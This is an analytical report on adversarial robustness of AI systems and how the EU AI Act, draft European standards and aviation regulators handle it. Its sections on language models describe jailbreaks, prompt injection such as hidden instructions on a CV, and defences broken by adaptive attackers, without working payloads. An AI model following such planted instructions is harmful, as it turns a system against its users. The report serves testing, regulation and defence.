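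As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and *J* for the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful permitted change δ to each image. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the error low despite these changes. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the computer alters the images to increase the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered images.

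A low result would guarantee robustness if training solved the inner problem exactly, but training finds only an approximate solution. For a few images, Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points and found that the results were all about equally harmful. This suggests, but does not prove, that the search seldom misses a much more harmful change. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, their best network had a robust accuracy of 46%. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence a year later and did not lower that figure, measuring 47%.

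*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding the harmful changes typically makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The method also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A model trained with an L∞ limit is only partly resistant to changes measured in other ways, so a provider's use of the method cannot replace a test under the threat model in the rule.

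### The best results on standard benchmarks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on it with ordinary classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. These are the leading models:

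| Image set | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted. All four leading models use a technique, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), that developers add after training. When its developers tested a smaller network with an attack adapted to the technique, accuracy was lower than under the standard attack, although much of the improvement remained. The leaderboard's figures may therefore be somewhat too high, and its organisers invite outsiders to submit tests that use adapted attacks.

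A robust accuracy of 100% is probably impossible under these limits. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets became. They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model and estimated that humans would misclassify about 10% of all attacked images. In those cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but its result is a good reason to have people check test images before setting a threshold.

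### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Models that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simplified model of the data. Each input has one clear feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many faint features, which are almost useless individually but together indicate the correct label more than 99% of the time. The attacker can reverse the faint features but not the clear one.

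In ordinary data, the clear feature contradicts the faint ones in about 5% of cases, and the faint ones are nearly always right. Under attack, they contradict each other in about 95% of cases, and the clear one is right. The classifier cannot tell which situation it is in. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that it gives up by trusting the clear feature can therefore gain it at most 95 ÷ 5 = 19 points of robust accuracy:

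robust accuracy ≤ 19 × ordinary error rate

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the distribution of the data.

Real images may not follow this pattern, and researchers disagree about whether the conflict is fundamental. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the conflict to the usual definition of robust error. Under that definition, even a model that gave the true probability of every label would not get the best possible score. The paper proposes a different definition, but a provider selling a product today still faces the losses that Bunzel measured.

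Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Compare the leading CIFAR-10 model in the first row of the table with the best ordinary one, and assume that the ordinary model fails on every attacked image. If *s* is the share of images that somebody has attacked, the two models make equally many errors when

5.9 × (1 − *s*) = 75.28 × *s*

This gives a break-even share of about 7%. If attacks are rarer, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.08%, or one image in 1,300. The share of attacked images might well be higher than that at a border gate, but probably not in a hospital's archive. A duty to resist attacks could therefore make some products less safe.

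### Language models and the attacker's effort

Pixel limits have no good equivalent for language models. Attackers may try to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to produce harmful content that its developer has forbidden. They may also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that forbidden content is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no natural reason to limit attackers to small changes to an original input. There is also no formal test of harm. Automated searches find the strongest attacks on image models, but human experts still often do better than these searches against language models.

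Given unlimited attempts, somebody will probably get past the safeguards of almost any current model. A more informative measure is how often attackers succeed for a given amount of effort. If each attempt has the same independent chance *q* of success, then

chance of success within *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts and the same knowledge. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds 9.6% of the time within 10 attempts and 87% of the time within 200. Recent tests of AI agents set limits that differ by about this much. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker up to 10 rounds of queries, while *RATION* (2026) allows up to 200 runs per task and also gives the attacker a description of the defence.

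Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but they may never achieve some goals, however long they try. Testers should therefore report success rates for several limits on the number of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

The unit used to measure effort also matters. Attempts are easy to count, but an expert's attempt is more likely to succeed than a beginner's. Measuring effort in money accounts for skill, time and computing together, but the amount is harder to estimate. Under any unit, the effort required can fall sharply once somebody publishes an attack that others can copy. A provider can raise it again by blocking known attacks or suspending accounts after repeated attempts, which makes the system more robust without changing the model.

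Recent results resemble earlier ones for images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites one study in which adaptive attackers bypassed 12 defences and another in which they bypassed all eight defences tested. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two defences against jailbreaks became much less reliable once attackers adapted. As of 2025, however, most tests of defences for AI agents still used fixed attacks, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security*.

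Success is also hard to score. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, even if it misses the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so a rule needs to require a minimum level of usefulness too.

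Some researchers are more optimistic because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The strongest attacks are the ones that matter for a product that could help someone cause a disaster.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers already measure security by the attacker's effort. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try 2¹²⁸ keys. A law can require such a security level because it means the same thing for every product that uses the scheme.

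For many schemes, the figure depends on a hardness assumption, the belief that some mathematical problem takes impractically long to solve. One example is finding the prime factors of a very large number on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. They have not proved that the problem is hard, but many experts have searched for a fast method for decades without finding one.

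Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, and nobody has found such a problem that an attacker must solve to fool a neural network. Deciding whether a bounded change can alter a network's output is NP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest cases, and attackers usually find adversarial examples for ordinary networks quickly. Mądry and colleagues considered the comparison with cryptography and noted that researchers do not yet understand how hard many machine-learning problems are. They settled for resistance to attackers who use the common search methods, a weaker standard because it does not cover attackers who find a better method.

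The proofs also differ in scope, since a cryptographic proof covers every message and a robustness certificate covers only particular inputs. Confidence in a cipher builds over years because everybody attacks the same published design, but a provider that retrains its model creates a new target that nobody has yet attacked.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that training a network to match human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰. The defender would have to do this work, whereas in cryptography a number of that size would describe the attacker's work.

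### Red-teaming as evidence

Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Some people make a strong case that red-teaming by outsiders is the only workable measure of resistance to attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines mathematical guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work at large scale. Fixed tests also miss weaknesses. Outsiders found problems in all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, although each had passed its developers' own tests, nearly all of which included adaptive attacks.

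The main objection is that the result depends on the testers' skill, and this history supports it. The developers and the outsiders attacked the same 13 defences and reached opposite conclusions. An authority that had hired a team no better than the developers would have approved all 13.

This objection applies only when red-teamers find no successful attack. A successful attack is conclusive regardless of who carried it out, because anyone can repeat it on the same model. A failed attack could mean that the model is robust or that the team was weak. Red-teaming therefore gives authorities much stronger evidence of a violation than of compliance.

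An authority could use models with known flaws to measure a red team's skill. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on defences that others have already broken and on models with deliberate flaws. The authority could ask the team to examine such models alongside the real product, without saying which is which. If the team missed half of the known flaws, its failure to find any in the product would be weak evidence that the product is robust. The planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

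Another check is to hire two teams that work separately. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different weaknesses, so about five probably remain. The true number is likely higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones first.

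Testers' access to the product matters as much as their skill. Carlini and colleagues report that, for a 2018 study, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. With the original code and models, the team could have spent that time on attacks. Language-model providers also often change their products without announcing it, so a report has to identify the exact version tested.

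For small image classifiers, certificates and standard attacks together can put useful limits on a model's true robustness without red-teaming. For large language models, almost nothing except red-teaming works, and a red-team report is most useful if it gives the team's budget, its access to the model and its results on known flaws.

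## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand accidents and attacks, but it does not specify an operating domain, a failure rate or a threat model. Providers are supposed to find such details in harmonised standards. As of December 2026, the standard on attacks is still a draft, and work on a separate robustness standard began only in August.

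An amendment of June 2026 postponed providers' duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

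### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle.

The Act does not define consistency. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that researchers often measure it by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variance alone would be a poor legal test. A classifier whose sensitivity in four successive quarters is 96%, 92%, 88% and 84% has the same mean and variance as one with 88%, 96%, 84% and 92%, but only the first is getting steadily worse. A classifier whose sensitivity stayed at 60% would have zero variance. A rule on consistency therefore also needs a minimum level of performance and a limit on decline.

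Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. It sets no deadline and doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter, so it is unclear whether the Commission must encourage benchmarks for resistance to adversarial examples.

Under paragraph 3, providers' instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 extends this to the robustness and cybersecurity levels that providers tested. Providers can choose the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and a new scanner reduces the X-ray classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 60% while its specificity stays at 95%. The classifier now misses four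 times as many cases, but its accuracy falls only from 94.9% to 94.3%, so a provider who reported only accuracy could call it robust.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures. Redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans, is optional. The paragraph doesn't require a backup to fail independently of the main system, so a provider's backup could be a second classifier that makes most of the same mistakes.

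The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their outputs can influence the data they later learn from, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose the X-ray classifier retrains every month on the hospital's records. Patients it clears get no further tests, so a missed case of pneumonia may be recorded as "healthy", and the next version learns to repeat the mistake. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. One way is to have radiologists check a random sample of the patients the classifier cleared.

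Fixed models can cause feedback loops too. If a recruitment model favours certain phrases, applicants will start to use them, and the phrases will become less useful for identifying suitable candidates. Paragraph 4 doesn't cover this case, but Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to deal with it under paragraph 1, because such loops can reduce accuracy.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

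It is unclear who counts as unauthorised under paragraph 5. A job applicant who hides instructions to a recruitment model in white text on a CV is entitled to submit a CV. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, even though a product's own users often carry them out. On that reading, paragraph 5 would probably cover the applicant's hidden instructions too.

### Accidents as robustness, attacks as cybersecurity

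Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both accidental and deliberate changes. Nolte and colleagues show that the Act uses the word more narrowly. It assigns accidental causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity, so what researchers call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. For the X-ray classifier, the split works out like this:

| | New scanner or sensor noise | Tampered image |
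|---|---|---|
| The Act's term | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| Paragraph of Article 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Required measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| Planned European standard | prEN 18229-5 | prEN 18282 |

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 white paper on AI treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act, but Recital 27 still uses the older meaning. Although recitals are not binding, the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight, so a lawyer could cite Recital 27 to argue that robustness includes resistance to attack.

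The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 makes the boundary between robustness and cybersecurity less clear, because it covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A test of how a system copes with an accidental fault might therefore count towards cybersecurity but not towards robustness.

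The split also makes the legal duty depend on whether someone caused the error deliberately. Paragraph 4 applies if dust on a detector leaves a speck that makes the classifier miss pneumonia, but paragraph 5 applies if an attacker adds an identical speck to the image. An inspector who has only the image may be unable to tell which duty the provider failed to meet. Providers can avoid most of this difficulty by testing for both accidental errors and attacks, but an authority that brings a case should probably rely on both paragraphs.

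### How much resilience is enough

"As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "an appropriate level". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the appropriate level as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes more specific. On their reading, an appropriate level of robustness means "as resilient as possible".

Other articles of the Act limit how far providers must pursue robustness. Providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against one another, and keep the residual risk acceptable. A provider could make the X-ray classifier extremely stable by having it refer every slightly noisy image to a radiologist, but hospitals would then have little reason to buy it. On Teichmann's reading, providers must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate. Courts could use this test to decide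 when a provider has done enough.

Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard than for accidents. They suggest that lawmakers may have expected more from providers on accidents because providers largely control the causes of accidents but have less control over what attackers do.

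That justification is only partly convincing. Although a provider doesn't control which scanner a hospital buys, it can decide whether to train the model on adversarial examples. The lower standard would also apply where testing is hardest and ordinary accuracy is least informative. In practice the difference may be small, since both duties depend on the state of the art and on acceptable residual risk. Because no known method stops all attacks on image classifiers, neither duty can require complete resistance.

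The difference in required measures may matter more. Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, such as training staff to recognise faults, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Yet organisational measures can also help against attacks. For example, a hospital can make tampering much harder by limiting who may edit its archive. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take such measures against attacks, though Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to take technical and organisational measures to follow its instructions.

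### Systems and their components

Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research on robustness tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately, including every model, and derive the system's overall performance from the results.

Assessing components separately is not enough. In the London breast-screening trial, the fault lay in combining a sound model with an outdated threshold. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components can depend on one another, and recommend a formal description of how to evaluate the entire system. A certificate or a robust-accuracy figure for the model can be part of the evidence under Article 15, but a provider would still need to test the installed system.

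### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The related recital mentions theft of the model, cyberattacks and attempts to get around its safety measures, which would include jailbreaks.

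According to Nolte and colleagues, the Act has no matching robustness requirement for general-purpose models. A provider doesn't breach Article 55 if its chatbot gives a different answer whenever a user rephrases a question. But a company that builds the same model into a recruitment system must meet Article 15 for that system, making it responsible for weaknesses in a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

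Lawyers might argue over whether an "adequate" level of cybersecurity is lower than an "appropriate" one. Nolte and colleagues see some reason for a lower standard, since nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model. They also found that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both terms, which suggests that the two mean the same thing.

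The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific than Article 55. Signatories commit to naming the kinds of attackers that their security measures should stop, which is part of a threat model. They also commit to safety measures that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking.

The Code covers organisation as well as technology. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment under which providers must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This structure gives an authority someone to question when a model fails, though it doesn't make the model harder to attack.

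### The state of the standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for this work, to deliver standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. This presumption covers a provider's quality management but does not extend to the robustness of its product.

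Older accounts of the robustness standard are out of date because the drafters have reorganised the series it belongs to. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a series on trustworthy AI ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards body, ISS. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as "Transparency". Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

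Robustness is now Part 5. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives Part 5's starting date as 4 August 2026. Another DIN page is likely to cause confusion because it still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below the title describes transparency.

| Standard | Subject | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
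| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft published in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started in August 2026 |

The robustness standard could easily arrive late. According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, the Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average and wants to reduce this to four. Four years from the project's start in August 2026 would be August 2030, but the duties for stand-alone systems begin only 16 months after the start. The drafters can presumably reuse material from the old Part 2, so they may need much less time than average. If they don't finish in time, providers will have to prove by other means that their systems are robust. The guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying Article 15 could fill part of the gap.

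### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC issued for comment in May 2026, explains in detail how to meet paragraph 5. Providers first describe the circumstances in which the system works, then identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks. They choose measures against each kind of attack, test them and document the results. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so providers also need ordinary security measures, such as protecting passwords.

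To decide which weaknesses are specific to AI, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the provider replaced the AI model with fixed rules written by people. If a weakness would then disappear, it is specific to AI. An image classifier's sensitivity to tiny pixel changes would normally count as specific to AI. A stolen password for the hospital archive would not, because it would be just as dangerous with any software.

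The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, compared with a typical or expected input, that makes the AI system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. This is close to the usual scientific meaning, but it leaves room for dispute:

- The definition gives no norm or distance for "small". Stickers that cover part of an object are small on one measure and large on another.
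- It refers to the behaviour of the system, not the model. If a radiologist catches every error that an altered X-ray causes in the model, the provider could argue that the image is not an adversarial example.

The draft's broader term "model evasion" may cover some of what this definition omits. It includes any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The draft also covers prompt injection, whether the attacker hides the instructions in a document or types them directly into the system.

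The chapter on testing has sections on which adversarial attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, and red-teaming. The attacker's budget and the size of the permitted changes are also important parts of a threat model, and a test result means little without them, but they have no sections of their own.

The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long and must apply to every kind of high-risk system, so it can hardly contain numerical limits for individual products. According to the scope statement, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given goal. If providers set their own goals, two of them could apply the same criteria correctly and still sell products with very different levels of resistance.

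Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may also use another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible, because certificates that work for a small image classifier are not available for a chatbot. It could also let providers avoid techniques too easily, since "reasonably attainable" partly depends on how much they are willing to spend. An assessor would need enough expertise to challenge the justification.

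The draft states that it gives no guarantee against all possible attacks. No standard could honestly give one, because so many published defences have failed. But the disclaimer shouldn't excuse providers from making narrower claims. A provider can guarantee that no pixel change within a stated distance will alter the model's answer for a particular image, or report how often a specified attacker succeeded.

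DIN took public comments on the draft until 15 July 2026, and the draft carries a warning that it may change without notice. Complying with it does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

### The Spanish guide and its 5% test

While the standards are unfinished, some national authorities have published their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), developed a guide to robustness in a pilot scheme with companies. The guide isn't binding, and it still names prEN 18229-2 as the future robustness standard.

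One of its examples is a system that detects false reports. The danger is that a few words could make the system classify a genuine complaint as false, so that nobody deals with it properly. The guide describes the following test:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports.
2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
3. Use the list to create new versions of each report, with 5% of the words changed at random.
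4. Compare the system's results for the new versions with those for the originals.

In Freiesleben and Grote's schema, this test specifies the target, the modifier and the domain, but not the tolerance, which is how many classifications may change before the system fails. The 5% figure in the guide is only an illustration, so it isn't an official limit for other providers.

The test is also much better at finding accidental weaknesses than deliberate ones. A report of 200 words has 10 changed words in each new version. Suppose the system gives the wrong answer only if three particular words change together. The chance that a random version changes all three is

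(10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 1 in 11,000

Even then, the replacements might not cause the error. A person who knows which words to change can cause it every time. Random replacements can also produce nonsense or reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a different answer may be correct. A better test for ordinary use would replace words with synonyms or typical spelling mistakes.

Elsewhere, the guide calls for high-risk systems to have both local robustness, around individual inputs, and global robustness, which it describes as a guarantee for all possible inputs in a valid range. Most providers cannot meet this demand. Engineers have proved such properties for the small networks in ACAS Xu but cannot do so for an X-ray classifier.

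Another example, on resilience to faults, is a system that recommends employees for promotion but may lack information about some of them, which could put them at a disadvantage. The guide suggests listing everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps, and producing an alternative ranking that estimates the missing values. Both ideas are useful, but in many companies the list would include about half of the employees. It would work better to list only those whose ranking changes by more than a set amount because of missing data.

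Providers can also revise the level of robustness they promise. Under the guide, if a system no longer meets its documented level and the provider cannot fix it, the provider should update the documentation and notify the organisations using the system. This informs customers, but in effect it lets the provider lower its own standard. Unless the regulator sets a minimum, the provider could do this repeatedly.

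### General standards or separate ones for each field

Tamponi and colleagues blame much of the vagueness on the Act applying the same duties to recruitment software, medical devices and police systems. They propose general standards that define common terms and principles, and separate standards for each field that identify the relevant changes and tests. Providers would also contribute to a shared collection of methods that could grow as research advances.

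The Spanish example supports their argument. A 5% word change makes sense for written reports but not for X-rays, and a limit of 2 brightness levels per pixel makes no sense for a CV. A general standard has to leave such choices to the provider of each product, who often has an interest in choosing an easy test.

There are also good reasons to prefer general standards. Attacks change faster than committees can work, so a standard that listed particular attacks would soon be out of date. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although they want clearer definitions. Separate standards would also create more work for committees that have already missed their deadline. A company with products in several fields would have to follow several standards, and a new type of product might not be covered by any.

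These reasons justify flexibility about numbers and methods, but not about what a provider must disclose. A general standard could require every provider to state what it measured, which changes it tested and over what range, and how large a drop in that measure it allowed. The ISO/IEC standard on mathematical proofs already requires something similar for claims made under it. Committees for individual fields could then add limits where the evidence supports them. Until they do, authorities will struggle to prove that a product breaks Article 15, and people it injures will get less help from the presumption of defect in product liability law.

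### Openness of standard-setting

Whoever sets a permitted failure rate also decides how many people may be harmed by errors. Companies that sell AI have useful knowledge of what is technically possible, but they also benefit from lenient limits, so it matters who sits on the committees that write the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained about how the Commission oversees this work. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission has not ensured a balance of interests. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

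*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a reply to the group's earlier questions, notes that transparency is one of the World Trade Organization's principles for standards. It is also part of the code of conduct of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which binds all participants. But such a code mainly helps the participants themselves. Outsiders need names and minutes to find out which company argued for a weaker test.

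On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply. Publishing minutes might slow the work a little and make some participants less frank, but a committee could explain why it chose a particular threshold without revealing who said what.

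Cost is another barrier. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard, which is a small sum for a manufacturer but would add up for a patients' group that wanted to comment on several drafts. In October 2026 the Commission proposed free access to harmonised standards and a greater role for small companies, researchers, civil society and public authorities. Gândul notes that the proposal follows European court rulings that standards cited in EU law are part of that law and must be available free of charge. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

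## What aviation, medical-device and vehicle regulators require

Authorities for aircraft, medical devices and cars judged safety-critical products long before the AI Act, and they now have to judge products that contain learned models. Their documents are more specific than Article 15 about which conditions a model must handle and what evidence counts, but they rarely state how robust it must be. Many of the documents are new or unfinished:

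| Field | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| Aviation | The same paper, proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| Aviation | NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Aviation | ED-324 / ARP6983, industry standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
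| Medical devices | FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Draft since January 2025 |
| Medical devices | FDA guidance on planned updates | Final, current version from August 2025 |
| Vehicles | UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Vehicles | ISO 21448, on hazards without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
| Vehicles | UL 4600, on safety cases | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |

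### Aviation: two descriptions of the operating domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects developers to describe the operating conditions for the whole system (the "operational domain") and, separately, for the model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs (the "operational design domain", or ODD).

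For a camera system that finds runways, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways. The operational design domain (ODD) would define this as ranges for distance, sun angle, camera tilt and other parameters. Developers use these ranges to select training data and, later, to check whether the data in flight fall within them.

A mistake in this translation can leave dangerous conditions untested. For example, if the operational domain includes snow but the ODD has no parameter for the brightness of the ground, the model could pass every test without being tested on a snow-covered airfield. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate one description into the other.

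Developers must also show that their evidence covers the entire operational design domain (ODD). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, argue that existing methods for showing this work poorly when the ODD has many parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost 10 million combinations. A developer can test only a small share of them and has to argue that the rest are safe.

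### Aviation: stability and generalisation

Aviation authorities want evidence that tests of critical conventional software exercised all of its code. Such evidence is nearly useless for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

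EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must perform as required, generalise to new data and be robust. EASA's glossary defines a stable model as one whose output changes little when its input changes little. With ε for the size of the input change and α for the tolerance:

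‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < α whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < ε

This is local robustness with some tolerance, which suits models that output a number, such as a distance to the runway. EASA gives no values for ε or α. The applicant proposes them, and they will depend on how the rest of the aircraft uses the number.

EASA treats stability as only one part of robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must also show that the model behaves acceptably in adverse and abnormal situations, and that the model must meet its performance targets under all foreseeable conditions.

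EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may do on new data. For a finished model that developers test on *n* independent new cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 test cases, the true error rate could be up to 1.2 percentage points higher than the measured one. Reducing this margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. Like any claim about failure rates, the margin holds only if future flights resemble the test cases.

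The FAA uses similar ideas but wants evidence about the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has discussed with industry, including "sensitivity", the change in output when the input changes, and "expected error", a statistical estimate of the model's mistakes in use. Applicants would set requirements for each characteristic and show that the installed system meets them. The FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the product they deliver.

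### Aviation: mathematical proof is optional

EASA is open to formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind certificates, but does not require them. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight. EASA and Collins found that these methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, which are all certification objectives in the concept paper.

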